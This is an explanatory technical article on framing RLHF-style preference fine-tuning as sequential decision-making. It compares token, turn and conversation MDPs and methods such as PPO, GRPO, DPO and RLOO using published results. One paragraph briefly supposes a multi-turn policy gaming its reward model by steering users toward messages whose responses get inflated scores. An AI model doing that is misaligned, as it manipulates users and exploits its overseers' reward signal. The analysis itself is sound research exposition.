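# Should preference-based fine-tuning of language models be framed as sequential decision-making?

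## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and where could sequential decisions enter?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT in late 2022. Most chat models since have gone through some version of it. Developers use it for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as helpfulness or the right tone.

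In the usual set-up, the model writes one response to a prompt, the response gets one score, and the interaction ends. In an actual conversation, the user replies, and the reply depends on what the model wrote. Critics of the usual set-up want training to take account of this by treating a conversation as a series of decisions, in which an early response can be good or bad because of what it leads to.

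The one-response format came later than the method itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare stretches of play by software agents in Atari games. Each stretch contained many moves, so people were judging sequences. When researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, people compared single pieces of text instead.

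### The standard pipeline

The pipeline starts from a base model, a network that has learned to continue text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first fine-tune it on examples of requests and good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions like it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the template for later work, used roughly 10,000 such examples.

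Next, developers collect preferences. The model produces two responses, y and y′, to the same prompt x, and a person marks the better one. Nobody can judge every response that later training will produce, so developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a numerical score r(x, y). This stage used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the response.

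A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices. It assumes that each item in a contest has some hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score, this becomes

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, that means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one.

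The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change any prediction. A score of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The comparisons don't determine how it relates to a score of 3 on a different prompt.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model is now the policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. Training looks for the policy that maximises

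E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy gives more probability to text that is unlikely under the reference policy. The penalty is included because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of a course on the same material that, without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce degenerate or repetitive text that happens to score well.

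This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy keeps the reference policy's probabilities and tilts them towards higher scores, and β sets how steep the tilt is. Suppose one response scores 1 point more than another. At β = 0.5 its odds against the other rise about 7.4-fold compared with the reference policy, and at β = 2 they rise only about 1.6-fold.

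As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. They use largely the same algorithms for these tasks, with the checker in place of the reward model.

### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step t the decision-maker is in a state s_t and takes an action a_t. It then receives a reward r_t and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. The return is the sum of rewards from some point to the end:

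G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and a policy that optimises for it is called myopic.

Three further quantities come from the return. The value function V(s) is the return a policy can expect from state s. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in that state and then carries on as usual. The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Q and V are tied together by the relation

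Q(s, a) = E[r + γ·V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the average runs over all the states that might come next.

A contextual bandit is the one-step version of this setup. The decision-maker sees a context, chooses one action and receives one reward. There is no next state, so Q is the expected reward and there are no future rewards for γ to discount. Lambert describes standard RLHF this way, with the prompt as the context and the complete response as the action.

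The problem is one-step because the model's response has no effect on the next prompt, which training draws from a dataset. This is true even when the prompt contains ten earlier turns of a conversation and the model takes all of them into account.

### How the training algorithms differ

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They sample outputs, estimate the advantage of each, and raise or lower its probability accordingly. REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each output's reward. A variant called RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. Value-based methods first learn a Q-function, then derive a policy that favours actions with high Q.

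Early RLHF systems used a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains an additional network, the critic, to estimate V at every token, which gives each token its own advantage. To keep training stable, PPO stops rewarding further change in a token's probability once it has moved by more than a small fraction since the model wrote the response.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is used as the advantage for every token in that response.

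Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above gives the reward as β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the preference pairs, widening the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses relative to the reference policy.

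PPO and GRPO normally work online, meaning that they score and train on responses generated by the current policy. Basic DPO works offline, using a fixed set of response pairs that may come from other models or earlier versions of the policy. Lambert cites several comparisons in which DPO performed slightly worse than the online methods, but adds that developers still use it widely because it is much simpler. Online RLHF needs no new human judgements during training because the reward model supplies the scores. Online training on whole conversations is harder because somebody has to write the user's side. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by using a fixed set of recorded interactions.

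### Tokens, turns and conversations

An MDP can describe a language model at more than one scale, and much confusion comes from arguments that move between scales without notice.

| Scale | State | Action | What comes next | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The prompt and the text so far | The next token | The same text with the token added | One score, at the last token |
| Turn | The conversation so far | One complete response | The user's reply | A score per response, or one at the end |
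| Conversation | The user and the task at the outset | Everything the model writes, from first message to last | Nothing, unless the user comes back | One verdict on the whole |

At the token level, transitions are deterministic because the next state is always the old text plus the token the model chose. The relation between Q and V therefore no longer needs an average over next states and becomes Q(s, a) = r + γ·V(s′). Training can also restart from any half-finished sentence and try a different continuation without input from a person. It is a separate question whether treating each token as a decision helps, since the whole response can also be treated as a single decision.

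Turns are different because the user's reply is random from the model's point of view. The same response may bring thanks from one person, a correction from another and silence from a third. Q must average over those replies, and finding out where a different response would have led requires a real or simulated user. Sergey Levine, a reinforcement-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also points out that much of the real state of a conversation is hidden in the speakers' minds. For example, the transcript may leave out what the user wanted.

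*Turn-PPO* (2025) sets up an MDP at this scale for agents that use tools. The input at each turn can be a user's message or a program's output, and the ordinary single-response setting is the special case with only one turn. Single-turn methods assume that a reward directly follows each action, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes, but in longer interactions the outcome may appear only after many exchanges. Training then requires credit assignment, or working out which earlier actions were responsible for a later reward.

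At the conversation level, the judgment applies to a whole interaction, so it can cover things that no single response contains, such as whether the user's problem was solved or how long that took. The judgment alone doesn't show which turn deserves the credit.

RLHF implementations almost always set the discount factor γ to 1, which applies no discounting across the tokens of a response. Lambert sees no principled reason to count earlier tokens for less. The formal objective of standard RLHF is still myopic across turns, because the episode ends with the response and everything the user does afterwards has zero weight. Lambert expects that discounting may matter again as models take real multi-step actions such as running code and browsing the web.

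Reward-model scores have no fixed zero point, which also matters when there are several turns. In a one-step problem, it does no harm if all the responses to one prompt score 5 points too high, because the model cannot choose its prompts. In a conversation, the model's responses influence which prompt it sees next, so a policy that maximises the sum of scores could gain by steering users towards the kinds of message whose responses the reward model scores too high.

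### Satisfying preferences or pursuing a goal

Levine (2022) made an early case against one-response training in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*. Levine posted the essay on the blog *Learning and Control* on 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Levine welcomed ChatGPT's use of reinforcement learning but thought interactive tasks call for a different use of it. A developer can view language generation as producing outputs that satisfy users' preferences, or as "selecting goal-directed actions in a sequential process". Levine's evidence was that ChatGPT wrote uncannily compelling answers but almost never asked the user a clarifying question.

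This is weak evidence, because it is one observer's impression of a system a few days old. A model may also fail to ask questions for reasons unrelated to how many future turns its training takes into account. The examples of what preference judgements leave out are stronger evidence. A tutoring system might take its reward from the student's mark in an exam after the lesson, which an annotator cannot supply from reading a single explanation. Recommendation systems already learn from signals of this sort, such as clicks, without anyone stating a preference. Levine also describes an experiment in which a model asked questions about a picture it could not see and was penalised whenever the other speaker's answer was uninformative, so its reward depended on words it did not write.

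However, the distinction combines where the reward comes from (people's comparisons or the result of a task) with how many decisions it covers, and these can vary separately. The people who compared stretches of Atari play in 2017 were stating preferences about sequences. A model rewarded for solving a mathematics problem correctly in one response is trained towards a goal in a single step. Training can become sequential and still use human preferences if people judge longer stretches of interaction. Levine proposed learning from recorded human conversations, which is one of several ways to take later steps into account.

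### The football question

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a request that depends on what "football" means. GPT-4 and Gemini, two leading models of the time, both answered as if the word had only one meaning. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this results from how preference data is labelled. Annotators see the conversation only up to the response, so a complete answer that assumes too much can look better than a clarifying question that has not yet led to a useful answer.

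Suppose a user asks who the highest-paid football player is, and 60% of the people who ask this mean soccer while 40% mean American football. If the model immediately names a soccer player, the soccer group is fully satisfied, for a final outcome of 1.0. The others have to correct the model before they get their answer, so their outcome is 0.5. The average outcome is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the model first asks which sport the user means, everyone gets the right answer after a slight delay, for an outcome of 0.95.

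In the terms above, the state is the user's message, and Q is 0.8 for answering and 0.95 for asking. A policy that answers 90% of the time and asks 10% of the time has a value V in this state of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.815. The advantage is 0.135 for asking and −0.015 for answering, so a policy-gradient method with accurate estimates would make the policy ask more often.

The result can change if later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per turn. If the reward arrives at the turn when the user gets the right answer, the soccer group's 1.0 comes immediately and every other reward comes one turn later. The direct answer is then worth 0.6 + 0.2γ and the question is worth 0.95γ. At γ = 0, the direct answer is worth 0.6 and the question is worth 0, so a myopic policy never asks. The two are equal at γ = 0.8, and asking is better only above that value.

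A one-step method could still ask the question. If annotators thought ahead and scored the question at 0.95 and the other response at 0.8, a contextual bandit would pick the question without modelling a second turn. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses this by giving a single-turn optimiser a multi-turn Q-function as its reward model. The choice for the football question therefore depends on whether the score for the first response already includes what the user will do next.

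## Is writing one response many decisions or one?

Researchers can model a response as hundreds of decisions, one per token, in a token-level MDP, or as one decision in a contextual bandit. When the only reward comes at the end, without discounting (γ = 1), the two models have the same objective and average gradient. They can still lead to different training methods, because the token-level model allows more ways to estimate that gradient.

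### Why the two framings share an objective

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | s_t),

where y_t is token t and s_t is the state before it. If the response is one action with reward R, REINFORCE follows the gradient

E[R · ∇log π(y|x)] = E[Σ_t R · ∇log π(y_t | s_t)].

Here ∇log π is the change in the model's parameters that raises the log-probability fastest.

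At the token level, REINFORCE multiplies each token's term in the gradient by the return from that token onwards. Every reward before the last is zero and nothing is discounted, so that return is always R, the reward for the whole response. The gradient estimate is therefore the same as when the whole response is treated as one action, even for a single sampled response. Discounting would make the two estimates differ. At γ = 0.99, the term for a token 200 places before the end would be multiplied by only about 13% of R.

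Token-level methods often subtract a baseline b(s_t) that differs from token to token. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, sets out the standard proof that a baseline does not change the average gradient, provided that it does not depend on the token chosen next:

E[b(s_t) · ∇log π(y_t | s_t)] = b(s_t) · ∇Σ π(y_t | s_t) = b(s_t) · ∇1 = 0.

The KL penalty is also a sum over tokens. The terms before token t depend only on s_t, so they act as another baseline.

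Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" or "Lyon", then adds a full stop or an exclamation mark, choosing each option half the time. The reward is 1 for Paris and 0 for Lyon. With a baseline of 0.5 for the whole response, "Paris!" has an advantage of +0.5, so training raises the probability of both the city and the exclamation mark. "Paris" with a full stop is equally common and has the same advantage, so on average training favors neither punctuation mark. A critic that correctly estimated V = 1 after "Paris" and V = 0 after "Lyon" would give the punctuation an advantage of 0 every time. This would reduce noise without changing the average update.

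Real critics are imperfect, and PPO also commonly uses the critic's estimates in place of part of the observed return, so errors in those estimates can bias the gradient. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that critic-free policy gradients using the full observed return dominate the literature.

### The case that the sequential framing is empty

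In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examine the token-level MDP behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. They identify two assumptions: the state is only the prompt and the tokens so far, and training spreads one final reward evenly over all the tokens. They argue that, under these assumptions, choosing tokens is only a way of assembling one large action, and GRPO becomes a form of filtered iterative fine-tuning. The model samples answers, a program marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

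To show this, they remove the KL penalty from GRPO's objective and assume that no token's probability has moved far enough to trigger clipping, the rule that stops rewarding further change. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the advantage can be factored out of the sum over tokens. With rewards of 0 or 1, correct answers to a question share one positive advantage and incorrect answers share one negative advantage. The resulting gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients that ordinary fine-tuning uses, with a minus sign for the incorrect answers.

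Samineni and colleagues tested the reduction on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. They sampled five answers per question. The table shows the percentage of test problems that the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 models solved.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
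|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, incorrect answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Filtered fine-tuning on both kinds of answer comes within 2 points of GRPO in three of the four columns. The exception is Countdown at 1.5B, where GRPO leads by 5.5 points. With about 1,000 test problems, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 2 points, so the gap is probably too large to call the two methods "comparable" there. On GSM8K with larger models, filtered fine-tuning scored 83.7% against GRPO's 82.4% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and 91.5% against 92.1% on Qwen3-8B.

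The word "supervised" is also misleading. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Raising the log-probability of correct samples moves the parameters, on average, along ∇p. Lowering the log-probability of incorrect samples moves them along −∇(1 − p), which equals ∇p. If every response counts equally regardless of length, filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples is REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1. The equivalence is therefore as good a reason to call this kind of fine-tuning reinforcement learning as it is to say that GRPO isn't reinforcement learning.

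Training methods whose updates point in the same direction on average can still produce different results. Training on incorrect answers alone also follows ∇p on average, but the resulting model solved no Countdown problems. This is plausibly because, when correct answers are rare, making one wrong answer less likely mostly shifts probability to other wrong answers.

### What the reduction leaves out

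GRPO and the filtered version differ in how heavily they weight incorrect answers relative to correct ones. Suppose one of five answers is correct. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 2 and each incorrect one −0.5. The filtered version used weights of 0.5 and −0.5 throughout, so the total weight on the four incorrect answers is four times the weight on the correct one in magnitude. In GRPO the two totals are equal in magnitude. This difference may explain the gap on Countdown, since GRPO still leads there by 4.9 points without the KL penalty.

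Clipping matters once training makes several updates from the same batch of samples. GRPO clips each token separately, while a method that treated the response as one action would clip the probability of the whole response. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, no single token comes near a 20% limit, but the response as a whole becomes about 7.3 times as likely. Samineni and colleagues leave clipping out of their derivation, but their filtered method still used it in the experiments, along with the correction for samples from a slightly older policy. Their experiments therefore don't show that ordinary fine-tuning would do as well.

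Removing the KL penalty made little difference in three of the four columns, though it raised the smaller model's Countdown score by almost 5 points. The penalty was already weak, at β = 0.001, and the reward came from a program that checks answers. The penalty matters more when the reward comes from a learned reward model.

Samineni and colleagues also offer an explanation for why responses get longer during GRPO training, which DeepSeek had taken as a sign of improved reasoning. GRPO's original formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so long incorrect answers receive a weaker penalty per token than short ones. If an incorrect answer has an advantage of −0.5, each token receives −0.005 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00125 when it is 400 tokens long. On Countdown, the 1.5B model's incorrect answers first became shorter and then much longer, both under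 GRPO and under filtered training on correct and incorrect answers. When the model was trained only on correct answers, its incorrect answers stayed about as long as its correct ones.

This is good evidence of a length bias, but the bias comes from dividing by length. In the derivation above, every token receives the full R, so nothing favours a long failure over a short one. Giving every token equal credit isn't itself a mistake, since the return from each token is R, but GRPO lacks an estimate of how promising each partial answer was.

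Such estimates can be useful even when a problem can be described as a single step. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, every move has a known result and the only reward may come at the end, so a researcher could treat a complete solution as one action. A solver would still benefit from knowing which positions make the puzzle impossible to finish.

### The case that the token values are already there

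In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) start from the same deterministic MDP and reach a more favourable view of the token level. The original derivation of DPO treats a response as one action, but they show that its solution also contains a value for every token.

Let V*(s) be the best achievable total from state s, counting both future rewards and future KL penalties. Token transitions are deterministic, so

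Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′).

The best token-level policy has the same form as the exact solution for whole responses:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp((Q*(s, a) − V*(s))/β).

Taking logarithms gives

β · log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The left side compares two probabilities that anyone with both models can compute. The right side is the token's advantage, with the KL penalty included in V*. Over a whole response, each V*(s′) cancels against the V*(s) of the next step, which leaves

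Σ_t β · log(π*/π_ref) = R − V*(s₁).

V*(s₁), the optimal value at the start of a response, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses in a DPO pair. Training on preferences between whole responses could therefore produce token-level advantages without token-level labels.

The identity holds for the optimal policy, which a trained model may be far from. It is also less informative than it appears, because any language model is optimal for some reward function, such as one that uses the model's own log-ratios as rewards. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how closely the learned advantages match the real ones. Comparisons also can't be used to determine when a reward arises, because penalising a mistake where it occurs and penalising it by the same amount at the end give identical totals, and therefore identical preferences.

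Their early 2024 experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The researchers changed the summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position. The DPO-trained model's log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors. This shows some credit assignment, but the evidence is a few selected examples.

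Rafailov and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several likely partial texts and extends each. If log-probabilities contain advantages, searching for likely text also searches for high reward. With five beams, the model's win rate against the summaries people had preferred rose by 10–15%, with GPT-4 judging on 256 posts. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell, as one would expect if the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

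DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely, and a further result explains why. The log-ratio, averaged over text from the reference policy, equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. If developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, as many do, those responses must lose probability on average.

Cai reads the preference labels, rather than the log-ratios, as the rewards in DPO. In this reading, DPO is REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, and the log-ratios only give more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Cai's reason is that swapping the labels would reverse the direction of training. The two accounts are compatible, because Cai describes what drives each update, while Rafailov and colleagues describe the policy at which ideal training would stop.

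### Random replies break the identity

The cancellation fails between turns, where Q* averages over the user's possible replies:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V*(s′)].

The log-ratios, summed over the model's turns, then give

Σ β · log(π*/π_ref) = R − V*(s₁) − Σ (V*(s′) − E[V*(s′)]).

Each bracket measures luck, meaning how much better the user's actual reply was for the model than the average reply to the same response. Luck usually differs between the two conversations in a pair, so these terms do not cancel.

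Suppose a tutoring model can give explanation A, which 80% of students understand, or explanation B, which only 20% understand. The reward is 1 if the student understands and 0 otherwise, and the model then ends with a fixed farewell. Let β = 1, and let the reference policy choose each explanation half the time. Then V*(s₁) = log(0.5·e^0.8 + 0.5·e^0.2) ≈ 0.544. The best policy's log-ratio is 0.8 − 0.544 = 0.256 for A and 0.2 − 0.544 = −0.344 for B.

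Suppose an annotator compares a conversation in which B happened to work with one in which A happened to fail. Their rewards are 1 and 0, so under the Bradley–Terry model the annotator prefers the B conversation 73% of the time. The log-ratios of the best policy differ by −0.344 − 0.256 = −0.6, so DPO's formula gives a probability of only 35%. Training on this pair pushes the model away from the best policy, towards the worse explanation.

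Other pairs offset most of this error. Across all comparisons of A with B, the A conversation wins about 64% of the time, and DPO would learn a log-ratio gap of 0.57 instead of the correct 0.6. The error can be much larger when outcomes vary more. Suppose a safe response always gets a reward of 2, while a risky one gets 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. The risky response has the higher average reward, 3, but it wins only 38% of comparisons, so DPO would make it less likely.

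*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives the same kind of leftover term for agents that receive messages from outside tools. The term is zero when the history determines the tool's output, and the paper's multi-turn version of DPO relies on that case. A calculator meets this condition, but a person answering a question usually doesn't.

REINFORCE does not have this bias. The probability of a conversation includes the probabilities of the user's replies, but these drop out of the gradient because, given the conversation so far, they do not depend on the model's parameters. Randomness in the replies makes the gradient estimate noisier but does not change its average. The policy-gradient equivalence therefore extends to whole conversations, as long as the replies come from users responding to the current policy.

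### Does feedback on each step make learning easier?

If one reward at the end is hard to learn from, developers could pay for feedback on every step, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision gives only the total reward for the response. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, for offline learning, outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as the number of steps grows, if the data adequately cover the relevant states and actions.

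Their method fits a reward to each step so that the rewards along every recorded sequence add up to the observed total. An algorithm designed for step-by-step rewards can then use the result. For a policy π, the error in its estimated value is at most of the order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(M/δ)/n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded sequences, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage: the largest factor by which π visits some state and takes some action there more often than the policy that produced the data.

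This is surprising because a reward that is too high at one step and too low at another can still give the right total. The proof relies on the fact that many sequences can pass through the same state. Different beginnings combine with different endings, so errors that cancel in one sequence will show up in another.

Coverage is a problem at the token level. Suppose the recorded policy makes 20 random choices between two options, while the new policy always picks the first. The new policy produces its sequence 2^20, or about a million, times as often as the recorded policy does. C is only 2 if the state records just the step number, but about a million if the state contains every earlier choice, as it does for tokens. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of DPO. Process supervision has the same coverage problem, so the near-equality still holds, but the guarantee may require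 an impractical amount of data.

A common shortcut is to estimate the value of each step by completing the answer many times from that point. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the reward for each step, because maximising its sum maximises the original reward too. Using Q-values instead can fail, because adding them up counts the same expected success again at every step. This can favour an answer that looks promising throughout over one that earns a higher final reward. In the paper's counterexample, the resulting policy loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

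Outcome supervision has weaker guarantees in online learning, where the policy must explore. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar near-equality between outcome and process supervision when some fixed distribution of states and actions covers what all the candidate policies do. The result holds for Bradley–Terry preferences as well as numerical totals. Without such coverage, they construct two-step problems with d-dimensional rewards in which process supervision needs roughly d² episodes for a given accuracy, while outcome supervision needs a number exponential in d. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that writing text resembles them, but they rule out a general theorem that the total is always enough.

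### Replacing the history with a compact state

In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) propose changing the state. In a token-level MDP, no two histories lead to the same state, so the model must learn when different histories require the same action. A chess player can choose a move by looking at the board, without remembering every move that led to it. Yuan and Xie want to give language models a similarly compact state that keeps only what matters for future decisions.

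The simplest example is a combination lock with ten positions and two actions, where every wrong action sends the agent back to the start. Two small networks were trained on it with Q-learning. The one given its current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while the one given only its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

They then trained language models with GRPO on Sokoban and two number puzzles, Sudoku and Futoshiki, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle. One version saw the starting board and its moves so far, another saw only the current board, and a third saw the current board and the full history. For Qwen3-4B, the average success rates were as follows.

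| Input to the model | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Current board and full history | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| Current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Most of the improvement on Sokoban and Futoshiki comes from giving the model the current board, and removing the history improves results further. When Yuan and Xie replaced GRPO's advantages with the exact ones, which largely removes the credit-assignment problem, the model given only the board still did better. This suggests that a compact state helps a model generalise across histories.

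Yuan and Xie did not let the models in these experiments reason in writing before they moved, because a model that reasons step by step often works out the next board for itself. The version without a board therefore had to track the position with no scratchpad, so the large gaps do not show how much a compact state would help a model that can write out its reasoning. During training, the puzzle supplied the correct board after every move. At test time, a second model predicted the board, and the theoretical guarantee includes a penalty for that model's errors that grows with the cube of the number of steps.

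Preference-based fine-tuning of a single response has no obvious equivalent of the board. The reward model reads the complete text, so an early phrase can affect the score of a repetition hundreds of tokens later, and a state that dropped the phrase would lose information about the reward. The approach fits better where later decisions depend on something shorter than the transcript. Yuan and Xie suggest the current version of a codebase during debugging, or the latest draft when a model revises its own work.

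## Do token-level rewards and value estimates improve training?

When the only reward is a score for the finished response, treating each token as a decision does not change the goal of training. It can change how quickly training reaches that goal, because each update relies on an estimate from a limited sample of responses, and that estimate may be right on average but too noisy to be useful. A critic can reduce the noise, but only if it can predict the final score from an unfinished response.

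### How far to trust a critic

Giving every token the final score yields an unbiased gradient estimate, but one with high variance, because a good passage gets a low score when later mistakes lower the total. A good critic reduces the variance, but a bad one can introduce bias, which pushes training in the wrong direction no matter how many samples are used.

PPO balances the two with a formula called generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from the change in the critic's estimate at each token:

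δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The advantage of token t is a weighted sum of this change and the later ones:

Â_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

Developers choose λ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus V(s_t). The critic is then only a baseline, and its errors add noise but no bias. At λ = 0, the advantage depends only on the immediate reward and the critic's estimates before and after the token. This removes most of the noise but leaves the advantage subject to all of the critic's bias.

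Suppose a three-token response earns a final reward of 1, and the critic's estimates before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. The changes from each estimate to the next, and from the last estimate to the reward, are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7. The first token's advantage is 0.5 at λ = 1, which sums all three changes, and 0.1 at λ = 0, which uses only the first. If the true expected reward after the first token is much higher than the critic's 0.6, the λ = 0 advantage is too low, and sampling more responses will not correct it.

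### The case for one score per response

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that preference-based fine-tuning does not need token-level rewards and value estimates. PPO came from settings where a policy starts out random and its gradients are very noisy. A language model has already been trained extensively, and at most points it gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. They therefore expected the noise to be low enough that reducing it further would not justify the added bias.

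When PPO was trained with different values of λ, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Turning off clipping did no harm, since clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

They then compared whole methods on summaries of Reddit posts and on a set of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 compared about 1,000 responses from each model with reference responses. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response.

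| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, whole response as one action | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a baseline for each token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beats PPO by 10 to 32 points, but the two methods differ in several ways. Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to isolating the effect of working at the token level. REINFORCE subtracts a running average of past rewards, while the token-level version trains a network to predict a baseline for each token and uses λ = 1. The gaps are 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, and the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points. The learned baseline therefore brought no benefit here, but there is little evidence that it hurt.

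PPO did much worse than the token-level policy gradient, even though both treat tokens as actions. PPO also uses clipping and relies on the critic's later estimates. Since clipping made little difference, bias from the critic is the more likely cause. On dialogue, PPO's responses shrank to an average of 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the token-level policy gradient and 47.2 for REINFORCE.

In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for long mathematical reasoning. Their method, sequence-level PPO, keeps a critic but uses it only to estimate, from the prompt alone, the probability that the model will solve the problem. Every token in the response receives the same advantage, which is the reward minus this probability. GRPO estimates the same baseline by sampling several answers to each problem, whereas SPPO needs only one answer.

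They trained two models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. The scores are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| Token-level PPO | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, eight samples per problem | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | – | 58.56 |

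At 1.5B parameters, token-level PPO left the model slightly worse than before training. SPPO beat GRPO by about a point, which is small for benchmarks that include two sets of 30 exam problems. Its speed advantage is more convincing, since it reached GRPO's best performance 5.9 times as fast.

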